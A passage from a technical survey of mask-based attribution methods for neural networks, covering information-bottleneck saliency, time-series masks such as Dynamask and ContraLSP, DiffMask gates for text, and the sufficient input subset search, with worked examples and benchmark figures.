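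GuidedGrad-CAM has a weakness that the table doesn't show. One of the two gradient-based maps it combines, guided backpropagation, hardly changes when most of the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. IBA's maps changed a good deal when only the last layer's weights were randomized.

### What zero bits guarantee

Schulz and colleagues present the bound as a guarantee that the network does not need regions with zero bits. An activation has zero bits only if m = 0, in which case the later layers receive pure noise in its place. If the class probability is still high, those layers must have produced it without that activation.

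This applies to the network with noise added. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still use information from such a region when there is no noise. As with any preservation mask, "not necessary" means only that the rest was sufficient, so one of the two dogs can get zero bits even if the unmodified network uses both.

A region that looks blank may not have zero bits either, since the formula for m never reaches 0. If all 512 channels at one position have m = 0.05 and activations one standard deviation from the mean, together they pass 2.8 bits. Spread over the 8 by 8 pixels that the position covers on the heat map, that is 0.04 bits per pixel, which would be invisible next to a face with 3 bits per pixel.

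The guarantee also holds only if the prediction stays the same under the noise. At β = 100/k it often changes, and a blank region then proves nothing. A subtler problem is that the optimizer uses the correct label to shape the mask. The rise in accuracy from 76.0 to 98.4 percent must come from the label, but the bit count does not include this information.

One check that takes little compute is to set m to 0 in the blank region and to 1 everywhere else, then run the network again. If the score does not drop, the network can produce it without those activations, even when the rest of the layer is intact.

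### A hidden unit sees more than its pixel

Even if an activation is unnecessary, the pixels beneath it may still be needed. Each position in VGG-16's conv4_1 appears on the heat map as a block of 8 by 8 pixels, but its activations depend on a window of 60 by 60 pixels, which is 56 times the area, so a typical pixel influences about 56 positions. If the map is blank over a dog's ear, nearby activations may still carry information about the ear. Replacing the ear in the photograph would change those activations too, and the guarantee doesn't cover that edit.

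Moving the mask to an earlier layer would shrink the windows, but it makes the bound worse. Q treats activations as independent, but neighbouring values near the input largely repeat each other, so the bound counts the same information many times. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, applied IBA to a photograph of a broom at progressively earlier layers of VGG-16. The closer they got to the first layer, the more the overestimated penalty removed, until the broom itself faded from the map.

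InputIBA masks the pixels in three stages. It first runs ordinary IBA on a deep layer. It then trains a small generative model to find a pixel mask that produces the same distribution of deep activations as the IBA mask. Finally, it optimizes a second pixel mask, using the first to set how heavily information is penalized at each pixel. Under the formula, a pixel that the first mask blocks completely gets the ordinary IBA penalty, while a pixel that it passes completely gets none. A penalty of zero therefore no longer means that no information got through, and the final map depends heavily on how well the generative stage worked.

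InputIBA's maps are much sharper. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrates inside human-drawn boxes on 1,000 images. InputIBA scored 0.476, extremal perturbation 0.421 and IBA 0.356. Guided backpropagation also scored 0.421, so a high score is little evidence of faithfulness. In another test, they removed the marked pixels from a small image dataset and retrained the network. Extremal perturbation did slightly better than InputIBA, but the gap closed once they smoothed InputIBA's maps. InputIBA takes 24 seconds to produce one explanation.

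### One mask for many layers

The choice of layer is a bigger problem in vision transformers, where attention lets every patch exchange information with every other. Hong, Kim and colleagues ran IBA at different depths of a large transformer and got conflicting maps (*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, 2025). For one photograph, an early layer highlighted a barrel and later layers highlighted different parts of the wheels. No single layer gave the best map for most images.

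Their method, CoIBA, uses one mask value per patch, shared by all the patch's channels, and applies it at many layers, from the 4th to the 12th in a mid-sized transformer. A patch with a value near 0 is mostly replaced by noise at each of these layers, so it can't regain useful information between them. Hong and colleagues argue that the information passed at the first of these layers is an upper limit on the average over all of them, so the loss needs only that one information term and a single β.

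On ten transformers, CoIBA had better insertion and deletion areas than every competing method. For ViT-B/16, its insertion area was 62.6 percent and its deletion area 13.0 percent, compared with 59.1 and 17.2 for IBA at one layer. It also did better than IBA when ROAD filled in the removed pixels. The position problem is smaller but remains, because the patches exchange information before the first noisy layer. β is 1 in the paper but 10 in the supplementary material, so it would be worth trying more than one value when repeating the experiment.

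### Bottlenecks in text models

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to BERT, a language model that represents each token (a word or part of one) by a vector and updates the vectors over 12 layers. They added noise after layer 9 and scored each token by summing the information over its vector. To test the scores, they removed the 11 percent of tokens that scored highest and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. They ran this test on BERT without noise, so it partly answers the objection that IBA describes only the noised network.

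| Dataset and task | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | **0.229** | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | **0.374** | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| RTE, a smaller version of that task | **0.059** | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| AG News, news topics | 0.029 | **0.036** | 0.033 | 0.008 |

IBA was better than the other two methods at finding influential tokens on three of the four datasets, but worse than both on AG News. This conflicts with the claim in the abstract that IBA outperforms them on four datasets. None of the methods changed the probability much on AG News, perhaps because many words in a news item indicate the same topic.

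For film reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best scores. At layer 1 the vectors still mostly represent separate words. By layer 9 each vector has absorbed much of its context, so a high score on "never" may partly reflect the words around it. This problem is worse in recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. When Zhang and colleagues applied IBA to a recurrent network's hidden layer, it gave high scores to every word of a review, while InputIBA picked out the relevant ones.

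### Image-text models

CLIP, a widely used model for matching images with text, turns an image and a caption into two vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It has no fixed list of classes, so Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, replaced the class probability in IBA with this similarity. Their method, M2IB, optimizes separate masks for the image and the caption, keeping the other input fixed each time. The image mask therefore highlights different parts of the image for different captions.

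They tested M2IB on web photographs and chest X-rays by multiplying each image by its map and counting how often its similarity to the caption increased. It did for 41.6 percent of the photographs and 45.9 percent of the X-rays, compared with 37.4 and 35.1 percent for the best competing methods. The maps overlapped with the regions that doctors had marked on the X-rays by only 22.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for an attention-based method. For the X-ray captions, RISE did much better than M2IB (57.2 against 35.5 percent), because a short text has few possible masks and random sampling can try a good share of them. M2IB took 1.2 seconds per image-caption pair, and RISE took 7.8.

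Wang and colleagues warn that the maps depend on the layer, β and the strength of the noise, and that M2IB sometimes marks only part of an object, such as a bridge. They suspect that CLIP needs only that part.

In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object that the noise makes M2IB's results vary between runs, that β can change the explanation entirely, and that bits can't be negative, so the maps can't show evidence against a match. Their alternative, NIB, multiplies all activations in a layer by the same number, raises that number from 0 to 1 in ten steps, and credits each activation with its value times the average slope of the similarity over those steps. This is in effect integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, without noise, β or an optimized mask.

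On ImageNet photographs, keeping what NIB marked raised the similarity in 53.1 percent of cases, compared with 49.4 percent for M2IB and 54.0 percent for RISE. For text, the figures were 56.1 percent for NIB, 25.4 percent for M2IB and 46.8 percent for RISE. NIB was also about three times as fast as M2IB. But NIB still requires choosing a layer, and the choice affects images and text differently. Moving from layer 9 to layer 3 raised the image figure from 53.1 to 57.0 percent and lowered the text figure from 56.1 to 31.9 percent. NIB also loses what made the bottleneck distinctive, since its scores are not in bits and a region can score zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel, even if the model relies on both.

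The newest successor, *TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026), deals with captions that don't fit their images. M2IB optimizes for the best match available, so it produces a map even if the caption describes something else. Huang, Liu and Jiao call these maps forced explanations and argue that no choice of β prevents them, because the loss weights every pair equally. TIB adds a small network that estimates a variance for each sample. The loss divides the matching term by this variance, so an unreliable pair has less influence on the mask, and adds the logarithm of the variance to stop the estimate from growing without limit. The same variance sets the strength of the noise in the hidden layer.

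In Huang and colleagues' examples, TIB leaves the map mostly empty when the image and caption have nothing in common. That is an improvement, but an empty map can result from either a mismatched pair or a poor variance estimate. The printed formula computes the variance from only one of the two inputs, so telling a right caption from a wrong one for the same photograph would require fitting the small network to each pair separately. Checking CLIP's similarity score before making the map would catch the worst mismatches without an extra network.

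## Masks for time series and text

A mask can also mark parts of a sequence, such as the hourly readings of a hospital patient or the words of a sentence. The formula m·x + (1 − m)·r stays the same, with one mask value for each reading or word. But order now matters, because a temperature that rises from 37 to 39 degrees means something different from one that falls from 39 to 37. The important part can also be brief, since one reading among hundreds may determine the prediction. The replacement r is harder to choose than for images, because zero is just a dark pixel in a photograph but can be an alarming value in a medical record.

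### What to put in place of a reading

Suppose a monitor records heart rates of 80, 80, 120, 80 and 80 beats per minute, and a mask removes the third reading. If zero replaces it, the record looks like that of a dying patient. A network that predicts deaths would react strongly, and a reader of the mask would attribute to the spike an effect that the zero caused. Replacing the reading with the mean of all five, 88, gives a plausible heart rate, but it is still 8 beats above the other readings because the mean includes the spike.

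If the earlier and later readings are also 80, and the mask replaces every reading with the mean of the five around it, the spike becomes five readings of 88. Their total excess over 80 is still 5 × 8 = 40, so the output of a network that adds up the readings would not change. The window mean also fails for a patient whose heart rate is 120 all day, because replacing each reading with a mean of 120 has no effect, however much the network relies on the high rate.

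Zero is much safer if the data are standardized, which subtracts each measurement's average over all patients. A heart rate of zero then means an average heart rate instead of a stopped heart.

### Dynamask

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, which gives each feature a separate mask value at each time step. For 31 features measured hourly over 48 hours, the mask has 1,488 values. Dynamask computes the replacement for a reading from the same feature at neighbouring times. The replacement can be a blur along the time axis, the mean of a window around the reading, or the mean of only the current and earlier readings, which suits forecasting because the future is unknown. With two earlier readings, this last option would replace the spike of 120 with 93.3.

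The optimizer minimizes

error + λₐ·(area loss) + λ_c·Σ|m at time t + 1 − m at time t|

where the error is the cross-entropy between the original and the masked prediction, or the squared difference if the network predicts a quantity. This is a preservation objective. The area loss comes from extremal perturbation, as does an optional search for the smallest sufficient area.

The last term penalizes jumps in the mask over time but not between features, since features such as heart rate and temperature have no natural order. Selecting one hour in the middle of a series adds 2 to this term, one for each edge. Selecting ten adjacent hours also adds 2, while selecting ten separate hours adds 20. The penalty therefore favours long stretches over brief events, so λ_c should be low or zero if a single reading may matter.

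Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a function that sums the squares of a few chosen elements in a time series with 50 features and 50 time steps. Because they wrote the function, they knew which elements were relevant. Precision is the share of selected elements that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant elements that the method selects. AUP and AUR average precision and recall over all thresholds on the importance score, from 0 to 1. Dynamask had an AUR of 0.58 when few features were relevant and 0.68 when few time steps were, while no other method exceeded 0.16. Every method had an AUP of at least 0.99.

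Dynamask's higher AUR here comes from its nearly binary mask, not from better detection. AUR is recall averaged over all thresholds, which equals the mean score of the elements that matter, so scores close to 1 raise it. On this function, integrated gradients starting from zero gives each relevant element a score equal to the square of its value and each irrelevant element exactly zero. That separates the two groups perfectly, but the AUR is only 0.14 because most of the squares are small compared with the largest one.

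The second test, called State, is harder. A random process switches between two hidden states over 200 time steps, and the label depends on the second of three features in one state and on the third in the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a GRU, a type of recurrent network, on 800 such series. Dynamask had an AUP of 0.88 and an AUR of 0.70, compared with 0.56 and 0.78 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients scored 87 percent of the elements above one half. Dynamask scored 32 percent above one half, close to the one third that affect the label.

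For a real task, Crabbé and van der Schaar used MIMIC-III, a collection of records from intensive-care patients in Boston, and a GRU that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of readings. Nobody knows which readings this network relies on, so they replaced the highest-scoring ones with the patient's own average and measured how far the output moved. Replacing the readings Dynamask selected moved the output the most, but the predicted outcome rarely changed. A patient's own average often resembles the readings it replaces, which is the same weakness as with the constant heart rate of 120.

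### Learning the replacement

A local average also handles repetition badly. If a series has a spike every hour, one of those spikes may mean nothing to the network, yet blurring it away creates an unusual gap. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, therefore trains a small recurrent network, NN, to produce the replacement while the optimizer adjusts the mask. Together they minimize

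λ₁·Σ|mᵢ| + λ₂·Σ|NN(x)ᵢ| + the difference between the original and masked predictions

The middle term penalizes the size of the replacement because NN could otherwise copy x. The mask could then be zero everywhere without changing the prediction, and the explanation would be empty. The penalty pulls the replacement towards zero, the average of standardized data.

The protection depends on the ratio of the two weights. Suppose the prediction requires one reading to keep its exact value v. Keeping it through the mask adds λ₁ to the loss, while copying it into the replacement adds λ₂·|v|. With both weights at 1, Enguehard's standard setting, copying adds less to the loss when |v| is below 1. With λ₂ = 0.1, it adds less when |v| is below 10, which would cover nearly all readings. On the State data, the AUR was indeed only 0.08 with λ₂ = 0.1, compared with 0.75 with λ₂ = 1. Raising λ₂ further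 to 100 hardly changed the AUR, so copying was apparently no longer a serious problem at the standard setting.

In the main State experiment, the learned replacement had an AUP of 0.885 and an AUR of 0.781, compared with 0.711 and 0.763 for Dynamask. On MIMIC-III, Enguehard removed the 20 percent of readings that each method scored highest, this time replacing them with zero. The cross-entropy between the old and new predictions, where higher is better, was 0.318 for the learned method and 0.106 for Dynamask.

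However, the learned replacement explains little of this improvement. When Enguehard fixed the replacement at zero and optimized only the mask, the cross-entropy was 0.305, which is 94 percent of the full method's improvement over Dynamask. (The table for this comparison seems to have two column headings swapped.) Enguehard points out that many measurements barely change during a patient's stay, so the dataset average hides much more than the patient's own average does. The fixed-zero version also drops Dynamask's area loss, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dropping it from the effect of changing the replacement.

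The masks gave the most weight to the latest readings. Removing the last 12 hours of data made the network predict survival for every patient it had predicted would die.

### Contrastive replacements

In *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to earlier replacements. A value near zero may produce a series unlike any real one, and a replacement close to the original may still reveal the class. Their method, ContraLSP, also trains a network to produce replacements, but pushes each one towards the replacements for a different group of series.

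ContraLSP first sorts the replacements into two clusters by how similar they are, without using class labels. For each replacement, it measures the average distance to the nearest members of its own cluster, D_own, and to random members of the other cluster, D_other. It then minimizes

max(0, D_other − D_own − b) + Σ|rᵢ|

with b = 1. Liu and colleagues want D_other to be smaller than D_own by the margin b, which requires adding b instead of subtracting it. If D_other is 2.5 and D_own is 2, the printed formula gives zero and exerts no push, even though the replacement is still closer to its own cluster. With a plus sign, it would give 1.5.

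Their second change makes the mask nearly binary. Each mask value is a learned number plus random noise, clipped to between 0 and 1, and the area penalty is the probability that the value is above zero. This probability is 0.5 when the learned number is zero and 0.16 when it is one standard deviation of the noise below zero. A small network takes the series as input and adjusts the learned numbers so that the mask follows trends over time.

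ContraLSP had the best AUR in their experiments. On the function with few relevant time steps, it reached 0.97, compared with 0.88 for Enguehard's method and 0.67 for Dynamask. On State, its AUP was 0.90 and its AUR was 0.81. Most of the gain in precision came from the trend network rather than the contrastive term. Removing the trend network lowered the AUP on State to 0.77, while removing the contrastive term lowered it only to 0.88. On Switch-Feature, another synthetic dataset, the same removals lowered the AUP from 0.98 to 0.92 and 0.97, respectively.

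Unlike a fixed average, a contrastive replacement can also introduce evidence for another outcome. If it makes a high-risk patient's unselected readings look like a healthy patient's, the selected readings have to outweigh them to preserve the prediction. The mask may then have to include readings that would be unnecessary against a neutral background. Plotting the replacement next to the original series is a simple way to notice this. Diffusion models that repaint part of a photograph to contradict the original prediction have the same problem.

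### Why the rankings keep changing

Results for these methods vary widely from paper to paper. The table lists results from four papers, including *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), on versions of the State test.

| Results from | Dynamask, AUP | Dynamask, AUR | Learned replacement, AUP | Learned replacement, AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar | 0.88 | 0.70 | – | – |
| Enguehard | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
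| Liu and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Jang and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

The AUP of integrated gradients moved in the opposite direction, from 0.56 in the first paper to 0.92 and 0.93 in the next two. Enguehard attributes the differences from the original Dynamask results to problems in the Dynamask code. The AUR of 0.01 in the last row means that the average mask value on the relevant elements was about 0.01, so the masks were practically empty. An unsuitable penalty weight or a replacement network that copied the input could cause this, so the low score may reflect poor tuning rather than a flaw in the method.

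Jang and colleagues have a more basic objection to the tests on real data, which is that opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose that removing one reading raises the predicted risk of death by 0.3 and removing another lowers it by 0.3. Removing both at once changes nothing, so a method that found both gets no credit in the usual test. They propose the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which is calculated by removing the readings one at a time and adding up the absolute changes. In this example it is 0.6. Their own method, TIMING, averages integrated gradients over many versions of the series in which random stretches keep their original values.

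The two measures rank the methods almost in reverse on MIMIC-III, with zero as the replacement:

| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing the top 20% (lower is better) | CPD over the top 50 readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | **92.1%** | 0.013 |
| Learned replacement | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | **0.366** |

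Much of this reversal probably occurs because the methods measure different things. If two readings cancel each other out, the smallest mask that preserves the prediction leaves out both, since the output is the same without them. CPD counts both as important because the network responds to each. A mask can therefore correctly identify readings that are enough for the prediction and still get a low CPD.

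CPD depends on the order of the top 50 readings, but a nearly binary mask may give several hundred readings almost the same value, which makes their order arbitrary. Jang and colleagues also warn that a method could inflate its CPD score by alternating between readings that raise and lower the output.

Tests on synthetic data don't require removing anything, because the readings that determine the label are known, but a network may have learned to use other readings. *xaitimesynth* (2026), which describes a software package for generating such tests, acknowledges this risk. The package addresses a different problem, which is that each research group writes its own data generator. Differences between generators may explain some of the disagreement over State. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) compares removal tests with tests on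 synthetic data. The two often gave opposite results about which class a method explained better. The experiments used simple series and general-purpose methods, so they don't show how often this happens with optimized masks.

Replacing readings may not change the prediction. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) cites a comparison of 16 kinds of replacement in which, for most datasets, the predicted label changed for at most 60 percent of the samples under any of them.

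### Adding necessity in 2026

Newer methods usually train one network to produce masks for many series, instead of optimizing each mask separately. *TimeX++* (2024) does this with an information bottleneck and tries to generate replacements that resemble real data. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) object that TimeX++ and its predecessor, TimeX, still look only for readings that are sufficient to preserve the prediction. In one recording from an epilepsy dataset, TimeX selected half of the time steps. Keeping only those steps preserved the prediction, but removing them lowered the network's confidence by only 0.001. The drop was 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS, the method Ma and colleagues propose.

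The same redundancy makes preservation and deletion masks differ in images. Ma and colleagues argue that changing one reading directly can break its relationship with the others, so TimePNS learns the hidden factors that generate the series and how each one affects later ones, rather than simply adding a deletion term. It changes one factor, works out the consequences for the rest, converts the result back into a series and measures the fall in the class probability. Factors that cause a large fall then guide the final mask.

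Ma and colleagues illustrate the idea with an electrocardiogram of a heart attack. A raised segment in some leads and a lowered segment in others are each enough for the diagnosis, but only removing the raised segment changes it. Both claims can be true only if some other part of the recording counts against the diagnosis, because otherwise the lowered segment would preserve it when the raised one is removed. The example therefore works only for a network that is not monotonic, like the image classifiers that Kelly and Chockler studied.

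On FreqShapes, a synthetic dataset, TimePNS had an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) of 0.857, against 0.832 for TimeX and 0.829 for TimeX++. It also had the highest AUPRC on two other synthetic datasets, although TimeX found more of the relevant elements on one of them, with an AUR of 0.387 against 0.316. The comparison leaves out ContraLSP and Enguehard's method, so it doesn't show whether TimePNS is better than the strongest masks optimized for single series. TimePNS also depends on how well the learned factors describe the data, just as inpainting depends on its generator.

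Dynamask did badly on FreqShapes, with an AUPRC of 0.220. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives the same figure and reports 0.752 for integrated gradients. The two papers' results for the older methods agree to three decimal places, so they probably come from one earlier run and don't confirm each other. Still, the gap is a reason to compare Dynamask with integrated gradients, which takes far less computation.

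### Replacing a word

Text has no equivalent of blur, because averaging a language model's vectors for "not" and "good" gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. The four common substitutes for blur each have a different weakness.

Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" gives "The film was good", which is fluent but has the opposite meaning. Deletion also moves every later word forward by one position. Replacing the word with a mask token, the placeholder BERT was trained to fill in, keeps the positions fixed. But BERT can often predict the missing word from its context, much as an inpainting model can redraw an object that was removed from an image.

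Replacing a token with a vector of zeros assumes that zero carries no information, which may not be true in a space of word vectors. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) introduces DiffMask, which learns a vector b to replace any removed token. In the usual formula, b is the replacement and z is the mask value. This avoids choosing a neutral value by hand, but b can also learn to carry information, as the replacements for time series can.

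### Gates that close completely

Intermediate mask values cause more problems in text than in photographs. A mask value of z = 0.01 keeps one percent of a word's vector, which later layers may be able to amplify. An ordinary area penalty hardly discourages this, as with faint patterns in images. The L0 penalty does discourage it, because it counts the mask values that aren't zero. It adds 100 for 100 tokens with a value of 0.01, but only 1 for one token kept in full. However, gradient descent can't minimize this count directly because it has no useful gradient.

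Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solved this problem for removing unneeded weights from a network. Their hard concrete gate draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + ln α)/β)

z = min(1, max(0, s·(ζ − γ) + γ))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), α is the parameter that the optimizer learns, and β controls how strongly the values crowd towards the ends. The second line stretches s to a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, for example from γ = −0.1 to ζ = 1.1, and then cuts off whatever lies outside. That makes it possible for z to be exactly 0 or exactly 1.

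With ln α = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.2 gives s = 0.06. Stretching turns this into −0.03, so the gate closes completely. A draw of 0.3 gives z = 0.09, and a draw of 0.9 gives z = 1.

The penalty is the probability that the gate is not fully closed:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(ln α − β·ln(−γ/ζ))

For the same settings, the probability that a gate is open is 0.77. It falls to 0.31 at ln α = −2 and to 0.06 at ln α = −4. Because the probability changes smoothly with α, gradient descent can reduce the expected number of open gates even though each gate may be exactly zero.

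DiffMask uses a version that can be exactly 0 but not exactly 1, since only a true zero guarantees that nothing gets through. (The formula in its appendix has the ends of the stretch reversed, which would close the gates that the optimizer wants open.) It also replaces the fixed penalty weight with a limit on how far the prediction may move:

minimize the expected number of open gates + λ·(D − limit)

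where D is the divergence between the original and masked predictions. The optimizer raises λ while D is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. For sentiment classification the limit was 0.5 nats, so if the network was originally certain of a class, the probability of that class could fall to about 0.61.

De Cao and colleagues tested whether such gates find the smallest sufficient set of words by comparing them with an exhaustive search on film-review sentences of up to 25 words. When optimized separately for each sentence, the gates found an optimal set in 33 percent of the sentences, compared with 9 percent for REINFORCE, an older way of training on/off decisions. The selected words overlapped well with the optimal ones, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 81 percent. The gates are therefore a useful approximation, though discrete search can do better when the text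 is short.

### Hindsight in masks for single examples

Even the smallest sufficient set can give a misleading picture of how a network reached its answer. De Cao and colleagues show this with a toy task in which a network receives a list of digits and has to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another. For example, it might have to decide whether there are more 8s than 1s in

8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8, 1

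The list has three 8s and two of the other digit, so the answer is yes. The answer is still yes if the mask keeps a single 8 and hides everything else. A preservation mask for this list will therefore mark one 8, although the network must have counted both digits to be right more than 99 percent of the time. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The optimizer starts with the answer and can search for the easiest way to reproduce it, while the network had to process the whole list to determine which digits it could ignore.

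Changing the objective doesn't help. A deletion mask also marks a single 8, because removing one leaves two of each digit and changes the answer to no. The same 8 satisfies the hybrid objective too, since keeping only that 8 preserves the answer and removing it changes the answer. All three masks would be correct about sufficiency or necessity, but none would show that the network counts.

DiffMask reduces hindsight by training small classifiers on many examples to predict which tokens the network can do without. Each classifier receives only the network's internal state up to a certain layer. DiffMask removes a token if any classifier up to that layer predicts that the network can do without it. At the input layer of the toy network, the classifier receives the digits but not the question, so it has to keep every digit. One layer later, the network has combined each digit with the question,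 and the classifier keeps only the 8s and 1s. This matches how the toy network works, filtering the digits in one layer and counting them in another.

De Cao and colleagues measured how far each method's importance scores for the hidden states were from an even split over the digits in the question. The divergence was 0.00 for DiffMask, 0.18 for the information bottleneck of Schulz and colleagues, and 0.27 for both exhaustive search and integrated gradients. This result is convincing for the toy network, whose inner workings are known, but in a large model a classifier may keep a token only because it is too weak to detect that the token is unnecessary.

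The same effect appears in a question-answering version of BERT. The model was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl and correctly picked "Stanford University" from a short passage. Exhaustive search kept almost nothing except those two words and dropped even the question, because a model given only one possible answer will return it. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the other place names. The model needed between 13 and 16 of its 24 layers to rule out "Santa Clara Marriott".

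Sharing the classifiers across examples also protects against a replacement that encodes the prediction. When De Cao and colleagues optimized the hidden-state masks and the vector b for one sentence at a time, the masks removed every hidden state at every layer. The vector had adapted to that sentence, so it could produce the right prediction without any of the original states. Enguehard's penalty on the replacement guards against this failure. For a mask on a single text, it is safer to fix the replacement in advance or learn it from many other texts.

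### Masks for prompts

The same gates can be applied to a large language model's prompt, with one gate for each token, sentence or retrieved document. The score is then usually the log-probability of the model's response, summed over its tokens. This sum can hide the prompt's contribution, because the model predicts each token from both the prompt and the response so far, and the mask covers only the prompt. For example, once "Stanford" is in the response, "University" is likely even if the relevant passage is masked. A mask fitted to the whole response therefore mainly explains the tokens that can't be predicted from the rest of the response, and explaining one such token at a time may be clearer.

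Hindsight is a particular risk when the prompt contains the answer, as when a model answers questions about a document. A preservation mask can then keep the answer and drop both the question and the reasons for choosing that answer. Keeping the question always visible prevents the most obvious shortcut. If a second candidate answer also stays visible, the mask has to keep whatever distinguishes the two, which is closer to what a reader wants to know.

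## Searching for minimal sufficient subsets

Intermediate mask values make gradient descent possible, but they also let some information about a feature through. Discrete search avoids intermediate values by either keeping a feature or masking it completely. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that returns a score, including one behind a web interface. Without gradients, though, it has to search a huge number of possible subsets by trial and error.

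### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, introduced the sufficient input subset (SIS), a minimal set of features that keeps the score at or above a threshold τ when every other feature takes its average value. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Start with all features. Try masking each remaining feature, permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the highest score, and repeat until nothing is left.
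2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the features in reverse order, last removed first, until the score reaches τ. The restored features are one SIS.
3. Mask that subset for good and search the remaining features for another. Stop when the remaining features together score below τ.

The first step continues even after the score falls below τ, because the score can rise back to τ as more features are masked. If the fully masked input already scores at least τ, the method returns nothing, since no feature explains a decision that the model makes by default.

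Suppose there are four features and τ is 0.9. The score is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both kept. Otherwise, it is 0.6 if feature 3 is kept and 0 if not. With all four present, removing feature 1 or 2 lowers the score to 0.6, while removing 3 or 4 leaves it at 1. Backward selection therefore removes 3 and 4 first, and rebuilding returns {1, 2}. Features 3 and 4 together score only 0.6, which is below τ, so the search ends.

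Forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that helps most, does worse. Neither feature 1 nor feature 2 helps on its own, so it adds feature 3 first. It then needs both 1 and 2 to reach τ, so it ends with three features, or all four if it breaks a tie by choosing feature 4. Backward selection avoids this because it evaluates each feature while the features it works with are still present.

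### What minimal means

Carter and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, masking any single feature of an SIS lowers the score below τ. Suppose an SIS has five features. When backward selection was down to those five, it tried removing each one and chose the removal that left the highest score. That score was below τ, because otherwise rebuilding would have stopped at four features, so the other removals must also have left scores below τ. Second, masking every subset in the collection at once also lowers the score below τ, unless the collection includes every feature.

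Neither guarantee implies that an SIS is the smallest sufficient set. If feature 3 in the example scored 0.95 instead of 0.6, it would be sufficient alone. Because {1, 2} scores 1, backward selection would still remove feature 3 early, return the larger set first, and find {3} only in its second search. Forward selection would find {3} immediately, so neither direction is always better. Removing two features together can also leave a sufficient set when removing either one alone does not, since neural networks are not monotonic.

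Repeating the search reveals redundancy. In the example of the two redundant dogs, a preservation mask keeps only one, but SIS returns each dog as a separate subset. If the classifier needs both dogs, SIS returns one subset containing both. However, the subsets cannot overlap. If {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both sufficient, the search finds only one of them, because feature 1 cannot appear in a second subset.

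### Beer reviews, DNA and digits

Carter and colleagues first applied SIS to a recurrent network that predicts ratings for a beer's aroma, appearance and palate from a written review. In their example, each subset contained only words about the relevant aspect. They also selected the same number of words with integrated gradients, LIME and single-word masking, but those selections often fell far short of the threshold. When they let these methods add words until they reached it, the selections became much longer. SIS had an advantage in this comparison because it searches directly for small subsets that reach the threshold.

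The DNA experiment is a more independent test. It used 422 datasets, each with its own convolutional network that predicts whether a particular protein binds to a DNA sequence. Biologists already know the short patterns, called motifs, that many of these proteins bind to. The subsets matched the known motifs significantly better than the other methods' selections. In the published example, the subsets formed short, continuous sequences, even though nothing in the algorithm favours neighbouring letters. The test assumes that an accurate network has learned the real motif.

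For MNIST handwritten digits, Carter and colleagues set τ to 0.7 and grouped similar subsets from many images. One group for the digit 4 consisted of parallel slanted lines, which don't occur in other digits. The convolutional network mostly relied on short strokes, while a simpler fully connected network used pixels from all over the digit. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is more likely to mistake other handwritten characters for a 4 if they share a stroke.

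They then gave each network the other's subsets, for both the digits and the reviews. One network's subsets were rarely sufficient for the other, which they take as a sign that the networks use different evidence. That is plausible, but the test is strict because rebuilding stops as soon as the score reaches τ. A subset's score may therefore be barely above the threshold, and even a slightly different network may score it below. Two networks may also respond differently to an image made mostly of average pixels. Repeating the test with a lower threshold for the second network would show how far short the subsets fall.

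### The cost of searching every pixel

A full backward pass over p features takes p(p + 1)/2 evaluations. That is 5,050 for a text of 100 words and 307,720 for a 784-pixel digit. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 features, it is about 1.26 billion. At 1,000 evaluations per second, finding one subset would take two weeks. Batching the evaluations shortens the wait but not the total work. (A later variant, Batched Gradient SIS, uses gradients to remove many pixels at once.)

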